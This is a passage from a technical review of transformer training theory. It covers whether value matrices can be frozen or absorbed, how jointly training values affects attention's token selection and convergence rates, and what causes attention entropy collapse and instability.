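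The embeddings can absorb the value matrix too. If we replace every token x with W_V x, we can set the value matrix to the identity, but we must also replace the query-key matrix W with (W_Vᵀ)⁻¹ W W_V⁻¹ to keep the attention scores the same. This again requires W_V to be invertible.

Most transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The MLP then receives z + W_V c, where z is the token at the current position. W₁ multiplies this whole sum, so it cannot rescale c separately from z. For example, suppose tokens are single numbers and the original network has value weight −1. Its MLP receives z − c, which is 1 when z = 1 and c = 0, and −1 when z = 0 and c = 1. If the value weight is fixed at 1, the MLP receives z + c, which is 1 in both cases, so no later layer can distinguish them.

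Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, work out when a whole transformer can absorb one of its matrices. An attention layer depends on its input only through the query, key and value vectors. Any one of the three matrices can therefore become the identity if it is invertible, provided that the layer receives suitably transformed tokens. The theorems are about the query matrix, but the same reasoning applies to the value matrix. They exclude normalisation layers, which rescale the tokens between other layers. Without normalisation, the replacement works

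- in any single layer, even with skip connections around both attention and the MLP;
- in all layers, if only attention has a skip connection;
- in all layers, if they share the same weights.

Each layer's input must be transformed by that layer's own matrix, so the MLP has to convert from one layer's transformation to the next. The MLP's weights can do this, but the skip connection around it is the obstacle because it also passes on the input in its old form.

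In their experiments, Karbevski and Mijoski fixed the query matrix at the identity and left fixing the value matrix to future work. Their 12-layer language model reached the same validation loss as a standard one (2.944) with 8% fewer parameters outside the embeddings. Both models had normalisation and all the usual skip connections, so the result goes beyond the theorems. But fixing the query matrix still changed how the network had to be trained, even though the network could do without that matrix. Karbevski and Mijoski halved the scale of the attention logits and raised the peak learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0016, while the standard model kept its customary rate.

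### The same functions, trained differently

Let M = W₁W_V, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. If both factors were trained by gradient flow, the chain rule would give the rate of change of M two terms, one from each factor. If W_V is fixed, only the term from W₁ remains, and M changes at the rate −G W_VᵀW_V. This rate is −G when W_V is the identity, but only −0.01 G when W_V is 0.1 times the identity.

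The gradient for the query-key weights depends only on the merged output-value matrix M, not on how M is factored. Fixing W_V at 0.1 times the identity therefore has the same effect as training M directly with its learning rate divided by 100. In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's two-number model, this change raises attention on the class-specific tokens from 36% to 96% when the loss reaches 0.01, even though the two networks can compute exactly the same functions.

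He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, derive the same rule in another form. If a weight matrix is written as U + βV, with U and β fixed and only V trained, gradient descent updates the matrix as if its learning rate were multiplied by β². With AdamW, a variant of Adam, the factor is about β. Setting β = 0 freezes the matrix.

### Trained models with identity values

He and Hofmann also trained language models with both the value and output matrices fixed at the identity. Their main model had 18 layers and learned to predict Python code. They removed the skip connection around attention and modified the attention weights so that each token initially attended only to itself.

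Without the skip connection, a transformer trained much more slowly than a standard one when its value and output matrices started as random orthogonal matrices and were trained at the full rate. Restricting the updates to these matrices recovered most of the lost speed. With both matrices fixed at the identity, the model essentially matched the standard transformer's training speed per step.

In another version, training could adjust how far each matrix moved from the identity. Nearly all the matrices returned to the identity, and the final loss was slightly higher than with fixed matrices (1.194 against 1.178). The first layer's value matrix was the exception, and He and Hofmann kept it trainable for a very small gain.

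When He and Hofmann restored the skip connection around attention, the result reversed. Fixed identity values slightly slowed learning, and trained values moved away from the identity. They say they have no satisfying explanation. Judging by the algebra above, part of the reason may be that W₁ can no longer absorb a change in the values without also changing how it treats the current token. This does not explain why fixed matrices did better than trainable ones without the skip connection.

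The choice of fixed matrix also mattered. Training was faster with the identity than with random orthogonal matrices, and models with random orthogonal matrices benefited from training them a little. By the algebra, both should be equally easy to absorb because both are invertible.

In November 2023, He and Hofmann reported results for models with 100 to 300 million parameters. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a BERT model with identity values scored 78.4 and the standard model scored 78.9, a difference within the variation between runs. These experiments show that fixed values can work well when the rest of the network trains. He and Hofmann measured loss and speed, not which positions attention selected, so we don't know whether the attention patterns were the same.

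A model can also train its values without a separate value matrix. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, used one trained matrix for both keys and values, which raised perplexity by 3.1% in a 300-million-parameter language model. That increase comes from tying the values to the keys, so it provides little evidence about the effect of freezing them.

### Attention logits written through the MLP weights

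*JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drops the value matrix on the grounds that it can be merged into the embeddings. The paper keeps the embeddings fixed and orthonormal (perpendicular, with length one), which in effect fixes the value matrix too. But it trains the first layer of the MLP together with attention, so each token's effect on the output can still change.

Let vₖᵢ be the weight from token i to hidden unit k of the MLP, bᵢ the total attention on copies of token i, and gₖ the error signal that reaches unit k from the layers above, including the slope of the unit's activation function. Tian and colleagues first consider attention weights that are exponentials of the logits divided by a constant. For inputs that end in the same query token, gradient flow gives

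dvₖᵢ/dt = E[gₖ bᵢ]

daᵢ/dt = v₁ᵢ E[g₁ bᵢ] + v₂ᵢ E[g₂ bᵢ] + …

Each term of the second equation is vₖᵢ times its own rate of change. With all weights starting at zero, integrating gives

aᵢ = ½ (v₁ᵢ² + v₂ᵢ² + …)

The derivation resembles the one by Lu and colleagues for a topic word's logit and embedding. Once the MLP weights are known, the attention logits need no separate equation.

For softmax, where the denominator changes during training, the relation becomes

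aᵢ = ½ Σₖ (vₖᵢ² − ‖vₖ‖² b̄ᵢ)

Here b̄ᵢ is the average attention on token i, and ‖vₖ‖² is the sum of unit k's squared weights over all tokens. This version assumes that b̄ᵢ stays constant and that attention is uncorrelated with the terms that drive the MLP weights. The first assumption is awkward because the formula describes how attention changes. In tests with a linear MLP, however, the predicted logits correlated strongly with the measured ones.

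To describe how attention changes over time, Tian and colleagues also assume that averages involving the error signal from the layers above stay constant. This holds if only one layer trains, and they argue that it holds approximately when all layers train slowly. In a one-layer classifier, though, this signal is the prediction error, which shrinks as the model learns. The predicted course over time therefore no longer holds, but the simpler relation between logits and MLP weights still does, because the error cancels out of it.

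With a linear activation and one hidden unit, the weights follow

dvᵢ/dt = Δᵢ exp(vᵢ²/2)

The constant Δᵢ is large for tokens that are frequent and strongly associated with the output. Suppose three tokens have constants 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The first token's weight becomes infinite at t ≈ 1.25, when the other two have reached only about 1.64 and 0.67. Their logits are then 1.35 and 0.23, so the first token receives all the attention even though its initial advantage was small. This happens in finite time only because of the model's assumption that the error never shrinks.

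With a nonlinear activation, the error signal also depends on how strongly the hidden unit responds. Near a solution, each weight approaches a finite target μᵢ:

dvᵢ/dt ∝ (μᵢ − vᵢ) exp(vᵢ²/2)

The exponential makes weights with large targets converge sooner. If two tokens have targets 3 and 1 and both weights start at zero, the first weight is almost at its target when the second is halfway. The first token then has about 68 times as much attention as the second. This ratio rises a little further, then falls to about 55 as the second weight approaches its target. Attention therefore becomes sparse and then spreads out again. The size of this later spreading depends on the size of the weights. It would be tiny in the paper's derivation, where the vector of targets has length one and all logits therefore stay below ½.

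Tian and colleagues saw this fall and rise in the spread of attention in a one-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in the top layers of deeper models. The pattern was weaker in checkpoints of the language models OPT and Pythia. At high learning rates, attention just became extremely sparse. None of the models had a frozen MLP, but the experiments show that attention need not keep sharpening the way it does in the max-margin theorems with frozen values.

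### Training the feed-forward layer first

In their 2024 paper on next-token prediction, Huang and colleagues avoid the interaction by learning the output-value weights from one-token prompts, then freezing them before training attention.

The separation makes the first stage convex because that stage doesn't involve attention. After t normalised steps, the cosine between the output-value matrix and its max-margin solution is within order (log t)/t of one. In the second stage, where the token scores are constant, the query-key matrix converges in direction with an error of order (log t)²/t, and the attention on wrong tokens decays to zero exponentially.

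The proof requires that exactly one token can follow any token that appears alone, and that no two tokens share a successor. Natural language violates the first condition, since many words can follow "the". The proof also requires orthonormal embeddings, a consistent ranking of tokens for each final token, and sentences in which the right token occurs at least as often as any wrong one.

Huang and colleagues say that the two stages decouple the layers "without losing optimality". If the first stage runs for T steps, their bound on the final loss levels off at a value proportional to exp(−C₀T) for a constant C₀ > 0, so a longer first stage can make the loss as small as desired. This shows that staged training can solve the task, but it doesn't show that joint training would follow the same path.

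In their toy grammar, joint training would at least start in the right direction. The four training sentences contain nine prompts. If all weights start at zero and attention is uniform, the first update adds up each word's share of the prompts that lead to each continuation:

| Word | Correct successor | Its total | Largest total for a wrong successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Verb | 1.5 | 0.5 |
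| Verb | Object | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Object | Punctuation | 2.33 | 0 |
| Punctuation | Subject | 1 | 0.5 |

Every correct successor ranks first, and the next update to attention then favours the right word in every prompt. Training on one-token prompts removes the wrong associations, such as the one between a verb and punctuation. This training simplifies the proof, but in this example attention would find its initial direction without it.

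### A second layer that starts much larger

In *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) train the query, key and value matrices but fix the linear layer after them. Sign gradient descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, moves every weight by the same amount η and uses only the sign of its gradient. They prove that when each training image has one signal patch and one noise patch, attention settles on the noise patch, so the training loss becomes small but the test loss stays high.

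Li and colleagues argue in an appendix that training the linear layer too would not change this result. That layer starts with weights of 1/m for one class and −1/m for the other, where m is the number of value units per class. The value weights start much smaller. The values learn the noise in a short first stage, which took only two steps in their illustrative run. In two steps no weight can move by more than 2η, which is enough to reshape the values but negligible next to 1/m.

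After this stage, the gradient pushes every weight in the linear layer further from zero, so none of them changes sign. The layer's growth does not reverse the direction in which it pushes the other weights.

The argument relies on sign gradient descent, which ignores the size of gradients. Larger weights in the linear layer make the gradients for the values and logits larger, so ordinary gradient descent would take larger steps, and the relative speeds of learning could change. The argument also depends on the difference in starting size. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, where all weights start equally small, the MLP matrices grow at the same time as the values. Li and colleagues only sketch the argument. A larger linear layer reduces the error sooner, possibly by different amounts for different images, and they do not work out whether this could change the sign of a gradient later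 in training.

### Whether token scores can still change

Token selection depends more on whether each token's effect on the prediction can change while attention trains than on which matrix a proof fixes.

| Approach | Can a token's effect change while attention trains? | What the approach leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity values with the other layers trained (He and Hofmann) | Yes | Updates to the value and output matrices, and their effect on learning speed |
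| Fixed embeddings with a trained MLP (Tian and colleagues) | Yes | Updates to the values and embeddings, and the shrinking error in the solved cases |
| Output-value weights trained first, then frozen (Huang and colleagues) | No | Any effect of attention on the values |
| Trained values with a fixed linear layer (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Growth of the linear layer |

The absorption defence does not apply to proofs that train only the query-key weights, such as Tarzanagh and colleagues' theorems with a frozen prediction vector, because they have no trained later layer that could make up for a poor choice of values.

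## Does training the values slow or destabilise convergence?

Training the values could change which token scores highest while attention is still moving towards it, leave the loss stuck above its minimum, or make training oscillate and diverge. Freezing the values rules out only the first of these problems. Gradient descent can still settle on a lower-scoring token, and attention logits can still grow without bound.

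### Keeping the best token best

Vasudeva and colleagues prove convergence for gradient descent that jointly trains the prediction vector u and the merged query-key matrix W on sequences of two random tokens. Both tokens have independent Gaussian coordinates, but the optimal token's have a standard deviation α times as large, with α above some constant greater than 1. The label is the sign of the optimal token's dot product with a fixed vector. Both u and W start at zero, and the loss is exponential.

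At step t, the normalised update moves u by a distance of η(t+1)^(−2/3) and W by a distance of η/(t+1), each along its own negative gradient. The proof rests on three facts, established together by induction:

- The optimal token's lead in score grows at least as fast as t^(1/3).
- Attention on the optimal token never falls below its starting value of ½.
- The largest loss on any training sequence is at most a constant times the smallest.

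Vasudeva and colleagues describe the attention on the optimal token as non-decreasing, but their proof sketch supports a slightly weaker claim. This attention rises whenever it is below ¾, and when it is above ¾, no single step can bring it below ½.

Each fact supports the others. A sequence's own contribution to the update of W raises its optimal token's logit in proportion to the sequence's loss and score gap. Other sequences can lower that logit, but only weakly, because the tokens are nearly orthogonal. Their effect could still outweigh the sequence's own contribution if another sequence's loss were thousands of times larger, but the constant loss ratio rules this out. With at least half the attention on the optimal tokens, a linear classifier can still separate the averaged tokens by label. The gradient for u is therefore at least proportional to the loss, so the loss keeps falling,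 and the score gap widens as u grows.

The first update produces the ranking. Attention is uniform at that point, so u moves along the sum of all tokens, each multiplied by its label. A token's score is then mostly its own squared length, which is about α² times as large for the optimal token. The direction that determines the labels hardly matters at the dimension the theorem requires, which for n sequences is of order α⁴n⁴, up to a logarithmic factor. With ten sequences, that dimension is more than 90,000 even if the unspecified constant is 1, and the label direction then adds less than 0.01% to the optimal token's score.

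Random labels would therefore lead to the same selection. The theorem shows that joint training can preserve an early ranking, but here the ranking is by length. A low training loss does not show that the selected tokens help on new data. The same was true in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, where memorised noise drew attention.

### Where the slower rate comes from

When u is trained, Vasudeva and colleagues state a directional error of order 1/log t for W, compared with t^(−3/4) when u is fixed. The conditions in their theorem give a slightly slower rate than 1/log t. The theorem guarantees an error of ε only after about exp(ε^(−4/3)) steps, so the error in the cosine at step t is of order (log t)^(−3/4).

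Most of the slowdown comes from the step sizes. Steps of length η/t add up to about η log t, so the norm of W cannot grow faster than log t on any data. With the constant steps of the fixed-u theorem, the norm grew in proportion to t. In both cases, the error in the cosine is of the order of the norm to the power −3/4. Training u changes how far W moves in t steps, but nothing in the proofs suggests that it changes how well W is aligned at a given norm.

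| | Fixed u | Trained u |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the step for W | constant | proportional to 1/t |
| Norm of W | order t | order log t |
| Guaranteed error in the cosine | order t^(−3/4) | order (log t)^(−3/4) |
| Bound on attention to other tokens | exponential in −t | a small negative power of t |
| Training loss | stays above zero | at most of order exp(−c t^(1/3)) |

The steps shrink because the curvature of the loss grows with the square of u's norm. If the steps for u shrink like t^(−p), its norm can grow like t^(1−p). A step then lowers the loss by a fraction of order t^(−p), while curvature can raise it by a fraction of order t^(2−4p). The decrease can outweigh this increase only if p is at least ⅔, which is the exponent in the theorem. Based on this calculation alone, the steps for W could also shrink like t^(−2/3), and its norm could grow like t^(1/3) instead of log t. Other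 parts of the proof may require the shorter steps for W.

Each step multiplies the loss by about 1 − c t^(−2/3), so the loss falls like exp(−3c t^(1/3)). The theorem has the correct minus sign, but the introduction of the paper omits it and gives the rate as exp(t^(1/3)), which would mean that the loss grows.

Training u is enough to produce this decrease, because the argument only requires the optimal token to receive at least ½ of the attention. Attention becomes sharp much later. With ten sequences and all unspecified constants set to 1, the theorem's limit on η keeps the optimal token's lead in logits below about 0.000007 × (1 + log t). A lead of 1 would take more than e^140,000 steps, so no run with these step sizes could reach the stage that the result about W's direction describes.

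The result for u is also weaker than the convergence to the max-margin classifier claimed in the introduction, since the theorem guarantees only a quarter of the maximum margin in the limit.

In their joint-training experiments, Vasudeva and colleagues dropped the step-size factors t^(−2/3) and 1/t. Normalised gradient descent still converged, and faster than plain gradient descent, so the shrinking steps seem to be needed only for the proof.

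Joint training slows the sharpening of attention under plain gradient descent, as in the two-token model of Varre and colleagues. Normalising the gradients removes this slowdown, so the rate in the theorem does not measure it.

### Reaching zero loss

Training the values can make it easier for the training loss to converge. *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies one attention layer with squared loss and a fixed output matrix W_O, and compares three choices of what to train.

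If only the value matrices are trained, the prediction is linear in the trained weights. Suppose there are N sequences of n tokens, with H heads and D coordinates per token. Each of the Nn positions has a target, and its prediction depends on a vector of HD attention-weighted averages of token coordinates. If these Nn vectors are linearly independent, which requires HD ≥ Nn, some choice of value matrices fits every target exactly. Each step of gradient descent with step size η then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηα, where α is the squared norm of W_O times the squared smallest singular value of the matrix formed by these vectors.

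Song and colleagues prove the same kind of exponential decrease when the query, key and value matrices are all trained, but under a stricter condition on the starting weights. The initial error must be small compared with a combination of the weight norms and that smallest singular value. They suggest meeting this condition by starting training either close to a solution or with large output weights and small value weights.

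If only the query matrix is trained, the paper does not guarantee that softmax attention converges to zero loss. The loss decreases but may stop above zero. With a Gaussian kernel in place of softmax, the paper does prove convergence to zero loss, again under a condition on the starting weights. The result requires Dd ≥ Nn², where d is the width of the query matrix.

The counterexample for softmax has one sequence of two tokens. The fixed value and output weights turn each token into a prediction of 3, so every attention pattern gives 3. If the targets differ from 3, the gradient for the query matrix is zero but the loss is not. The frozen values create this obstacle by leaving no difference between the tokens' predictions for attention to use, as equal output weights do in the occurrence task. The Gaussian kernel avoids it because its weights need not sum to one, so it can combine two predictions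 of 3 into a different output. Training the values would also remove the obstacle, because it could change the predictions.

The width condition, HD ≥ Nn, is hard to meet. Song and colleagues used two heads and 64 coordinates per token in their experiments. A single layer of that size would satisfy the condition for at most 128 training positions in total, fewer than a typical film review contains.

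These experiments trained two-layer transformers to classify film reviews and to solve Pathfinder, a task about spatial relations in images. Models with the Gaussian kernel learned faster than those with softmax and reached higher test accuracy on both tasks. On Pathfinder, the worst of ten softmax runs ended at about 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the Gaussian kernel. Plots of the loss around trained query and key matrices also looked flatter with the Gaussian kernel. But the experiments compared two kinds of attention and never froze the values, so they do not test the claims about which matrices to train.

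### Zero loss without selection

A proof that the loss reaches zero does not have to establish which positions attention selects. In the proof for joint training, Song and colleagues show that each query and key matrix moves by at most half its largest initial singular value. The averaged tokens also stay close enough to where they started to remain linearly independent. The values can therefore fit the targets using roughly the attention pattern that the random initialization produced.

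A head with one sequence of two tokens shows why large output weights have this effect. The prediction is the output weight c times the attention-weighted average of two values, the target is 1, and attention starts equal. If c = 1 and the values start at +1 and −1, joint gradient flow ends with about 72% of the attention on the first token. If c = 100 and the values start at +0.01 and −0.01, each token initially gives the same prediction as before, but the first token ends with only 50.005% of the attention. The loss goes to zero in both cases, but in the second, each token's prediction changes 10,000 times faster, so the error disappears before the logits move much.

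Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers*, prove convergence to zero loss in a more realistic setting. Their model adds a ReLU layer, average pooling and a trained output layer, and uses the LeCun and He initializations common in practice. A width that grows quadratically with the number of training examples is enough for convergence. They merge the value matrix with the ReLU layer's matrix and note that this changes how the weights train.

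Wu and colleagues prove convergence to zero loss with two scalings of the logits. Standard attention divides the logits by the square root of the width. The other scaling divides them by the width itself, so they tend to zero as the width grows, and softmax approaches plain averaging. The standard scaling gives a faster rate at large widths. But the guarantee depends little on attention being selective, since a network whose attention is almost uniform can satisfy the theorem.

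The max-margin theorems with frozen values make the opposite trade, identifying the selected tokens but leaving the loss above zero.

### Learning where to look and what to read

In single-location regression, zero excess loss does require selecting the right token. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) defines the task with two hidden, perpendicular unit vectors, k* and v*. In each sequence, one token at a random position has a mean along k*, and the other tokens have mean zero. The target is that one token's dot product with v*, plus noise. The model has to learn k* to find the token and v* to predict the target from it.

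The model trains two unit vectors, k and v, together. To simplify the proof, it replaces softmax with the error function erf, applied to each token separately:

f = erf(λ x₁·k) (x₁·v) + … + erf(λ x_L·k) (x_L·v)

Marion and colleagues prove that joint gradient descent converges to (k*, v*) or to (−k*, −v*), which gives the same predictions. The result requires a small step size and a constant λ. It holds for almost every starting point where k is perpendicular to v and v*, and v is perpendicular to k*.

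These perpendicularity conditions persist during training and reduce the problem to two alignments, κ = k·k* and ν = v·v*. When λ is small, their formula for the loss becomes, up to a constant and an overall factor, approximately

φ(κ)² − 2ν φ(κ)

where φ(κ) = erf(λκ√(d/2)) and d is the dimension. With d = 400 and λ = 0.1, φ rises from 0 at κ = 0 to about 0.95 at κ = 1.

For any given v, this loss is lowest when φ(κ) is as close as possible to ν. If v were frozen halfway to v*, at ν = 0.5, k would stop at κ ≈ 0.34. If v were frozen at ν = 0, κ would shrink to zero. Under joint training, a positive κ always increases ν, and the growing ν then allows κ to grow too. Full recovery of k* is therefore possible only if v is trained or already correct.

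The formula also explains why v learns first. With κ = ν = 0.05, a typical size for random vectors in 400 dimensions, φ(κ) is about 0.08, which is above ν, so κ initially falls while ν rises. Marion and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that v aligned much faster than k.

The conditions involve the unknown k* and v*, so nobody can choose a start that satisfies them exactly. Joint training from random starts recovered both vectors when λ decreased slowly, but not consistently when λ stayed constant. Convergence can therefore fail even though random high-dimensional vectors almost satisfy the conditions. Marion and colleagues leave the theory for general starts to future work. They report no comparison with v fixed at v*, so it is unclear whether training v contributes to these failures.

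*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) restores the softmax and allows the sequence length to vary. It proves that a softmax head can reach the lowest error any predictor can achieve. The head does so with v = v* and k proportional to k*, where the strength of the signal determines the length of k. Each attention weight then equals the probability, given the sequence, that its token is the relevant one.

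When the signal is weak, several tokens could be relevant, so the best attention stays spread out and the best weights are finite. Attention that keeps sharpening, as in the max-margin theorems, would make the predictions worse. Duranthon and colleagues give numerical evidence that stochastic gradient descent reaches this optimum, but they do not prove convergence for every signal strength.

### When attention collapses and training diverges

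In large models, instability usually means that the loss spikes, oscillates or diverges. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found that these problems often coincide with a sharp drop in attention entropy. Attention entropy is minus the sum of each attention weight times its logarithm. Over T tokens, it ranges from zero, when one token gets all the weight, to log T, when attention is uniform.

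Attention entropy has a proven lower limit that depends on the product of the largest singular value of the merged query-key matrix and a measure of input size. For 100 tokens, the limit is about 4.6 when this product is 1, about 2.5 when it is 5 and about 0.05 when it is 10. The value matrix does not appear in the formula. Under this bound, large query-key weights make collapse possible but not inevitable.

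To test whether low entropy can cause instability, Zhai and colleagues suddenly multiplied all attention logits in a vision transformer by ten. At epoch 10, during learning-rate warmup, entropy dropped almost to zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the drop was smaller and the model recovered, although its final accuracy was lower. Because the intervention acts on the logits, the instability can start without a change in the values. But the values kept training in every run and could have contributed to what followed.

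The proposed remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a trained number. In a test of eight hyperparameter settings for an image classifier, seven diverged without σReparam, and all eight converged with it. Because σReparam applies to every linear layer, including the one that computes the values, the test does not show which weights caused the divergence.

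Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one with ordinary softmax attention and one with QK-LayerNorm, which normalises only the queries and keys. With ordinary attention, entropy fell steadily, gradients grew and the loss eventually diverged. With QK-LayerNorm, entropy stayed higher and training remained stable, although the value matrices were trained as usual.

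They found the same difference in a small model made only of attention layers. To measure stability, they averaged how far the final loss was above its best value over a wide range of learning rates:

| Method | What it changes | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | nothing | 2.30 |
| σReparam | all linear layers | 2.18 |
| QK-LayerNorm | queries and keys | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | how logits become attention weights | 1.03 |

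Controlling the queries and keys helped far more than rescaling every matrix, which supports the view that growing logits are the immediate cause. Hong and Lee explain it by the variance of the logits within a row, which lowers the entropy of softmax but barely changes that of their ReLU kernel.

Other work also points to the query-key weights. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He et al., 2025) attributes harmful entropy collapse to a concentration of the query-key product in a few directions. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), a poor initialization is enough to produce highly concentrated attention that makes training unstable, so the concentration can arise without feedback with the values.

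The evidence is less consistent for language models. Zhai and colleagues saw neither collapse nor instability when they trained a language model on Wikipedia text, and they suggest that restricting each position to attend only to earlier ones makes collapse less likely. However, Hong and Lee found collapse in both LLaMA and GPT-2, which have the same restriction.

Low entropy does not by itself make training unstable. In the max-margin theorems, entropy goes to zero while the loss falls steadily. Hong and Lee link collapse to exploding gradients through a bound that contains the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix. For N tokens, this norm rises from 1 under uniform attention to √N when each position attends to only one token, or about 28 for the 768 tokens in their LLaMA runs. But a matrix in which each position attends to a different token also has norm √N, and it only reorders the tokens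 without amplifying anything. A large bound therefore does not mean that the gradients are large.

The values could still make an instability worse. Larger differences between values can make the logits change faster. The gradient that passes back through the values also scales with the value matrix. In *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, Baek derives a bound on rounding errors in low-precision training. The bound has three factors: the scale of the logits, the sensitivity of the softmax, and how unevenly the value matrix stretches different directions.

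Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Hong and Lee report a run with frozen values. Their evidence implicates the query-key weights but does not show how much of the growth in those weights comes from training the values at the same time.
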